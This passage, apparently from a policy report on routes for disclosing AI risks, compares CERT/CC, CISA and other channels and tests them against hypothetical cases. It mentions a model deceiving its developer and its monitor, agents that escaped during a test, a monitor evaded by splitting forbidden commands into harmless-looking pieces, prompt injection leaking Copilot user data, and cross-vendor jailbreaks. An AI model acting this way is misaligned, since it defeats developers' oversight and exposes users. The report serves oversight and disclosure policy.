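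CERT/CC has no legal power to make a company act, but its publication deadline gives it influence because the flaw will become public even if the company ignores the report. CERT/CC can shorten the deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, or extend it if the repair is difficult. No other body that could receive an AI disclosure promises to publish if the company does nothing.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards a report to the product's maker as soon as it practically can, and includes the reporter's name and contact details unless the reporter asks it not to. This default suits an independent researcher who wants credit, but it would expose an employee reporting a flaw in their employer's own product. CERT/CC does take cases where the reporter wants to stay anonymous, according to its *General Policy Questions*. Before publication, it may also share details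 of the flaw with other companies, outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure.

The choice between CERT/CC and CISA also affects legal protection. The trade-secret immunity probably doesn't cover a report to CERT/CC, whose analysts work for a private university. It is more likely to cover a report to CISA, whose staff are federal officials. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that anyone who wants CISA to act must use its new portal, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. A team at Idaho National Laboratory helps CISA handle cases and puts researchers in touch with companies, as the team's leader explained in Bean (2026), *Insights into the CVD Process*. The laboratory's staff may therefore see the report too.

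### The flood of reports in 2026

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (November 2026) reported on the use of AI to find flaws in the software of connected devices.

The institutions that process reports of flaws have not grown to match the number of reports. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. In September 2026 it stopped publishing weekly lists of new flaws and turned to helping companies decide which to fix first, because of an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports" (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, was due to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta,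 2026).

MITRE's contract to run the CVE catalogue came within a day of expiring in April 2025 before CISA extended it for 11 months. Companies were still assigning CVE numbers in November 2026, after that extension had ended. NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database adds technical detail to CVE entries, asked in August how to modernise the database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider system.

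In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching software flaws that AI finds (Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts thought the government's promises were overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to patch first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*.

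Because of the large number of reports, an insider's report now competes for analysts' time with many others that are often simpler to check. Analysts short of time can confirm a coding error by running the code, but they would need much longer to decide whether a transcript shows a model deceiving its monitor, and might reasonably leave that case to someone else.

### Which AI risks fit

AI systems have ordinary security flaws. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data, and the flaw received a CVE number. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked on chatbots from several companies. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which houses CERT/CC, has had a response team for AI security since 2023.

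| Evidence | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in a hosting service lets outsiders copy a model's weights | Good | The maker can repair the code |
| Hidden text in a document lets an attacker control an AI agent | Good | Users need a warning, and the maker can limit what the agent may do |
| The same prompt defeats the safeguards of several chatbots | Partial | CERT/CC can warn every company at once, but a complete repair may not exist |
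| A model deceives its developer during internal use | Poor | No outside attacker is involved, and customers have nothing to update |
| A company releases a model with safeguards it knows are weak | Poor | The main problem is a decision by executives |
| A company conceals test results | None | Nothing in the software needs repair |

Someone reporting the Hugging Face breach would have needed two different recipients. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a flaw like the one in Artifactory fixed for everyone who uses the software, but it has no way to deal with agents that had already escaped once or with managers who let the test continue.

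No law appears to give AI reports to these programmes special confidentiality, and CERT/CC's published policies describe no separate route for AI safety concerns. General cybersecurity law offers a little more protection. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, Article 47 of France's Law for a Digital Republic, in force since 2016, protects people who report a flaw in good faith and only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI must also keep their identity confidential. This could help someone with evidence that a French company's model servers were insecure, but not someone worried about what the model might do.

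Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must also have a disclosure policy by December 2027. These requirements create no reporting channel for the manufacturers' employees.

### The two test disclosures

CERT/CC would probably decline the report of the concealed incident. If it accepted, it would usually start by sending the report to the engineer's employer. Asking for anonymity would do little to protect the engineer's identity, because only eleven people could open the internal review.

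The engineer might still be able to report part of the problem. If the company bought its monitor from a supplier that also sells to other developers, the monitor's failure to catch forbidden commands split into harmless-looking pieces is a flaw in that product. The engineer could describe the trick without mentioning the incident or sending transcripts, and the supplier could fix the monitor for all its customers. That would reduce a real danger, but it would not address the missing report or the false public statement. The engineer would not have this option if the company wrote the monitor itself.

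CISA is a legally safer recipient, because section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity should both apply to a report of the suspected violations. But its subpoena power in this area only lets it ask internet providers who owns a vulnerable system, so it can't subpoena the company's logs. It also can't punish the false statement. It would have to refer the case, and the engineer could go directly to a better recipient.

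The lawful danger contains no flaw to repair. NIST and CISA should both count as federal authorities under SB 53, so the four people who wrote the memo could warn either with protection, though neither could stop the training run. Even if CERT/CC took the case, its threat to publish would not help, because its 45-day deadline would fall three days after training starts. A standard on how closely people must review code that AI agents write would address the danger more directly, and the four could argue for one without revealing the training plan. But ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard, so it would probably come too late for a training run that will last three months.
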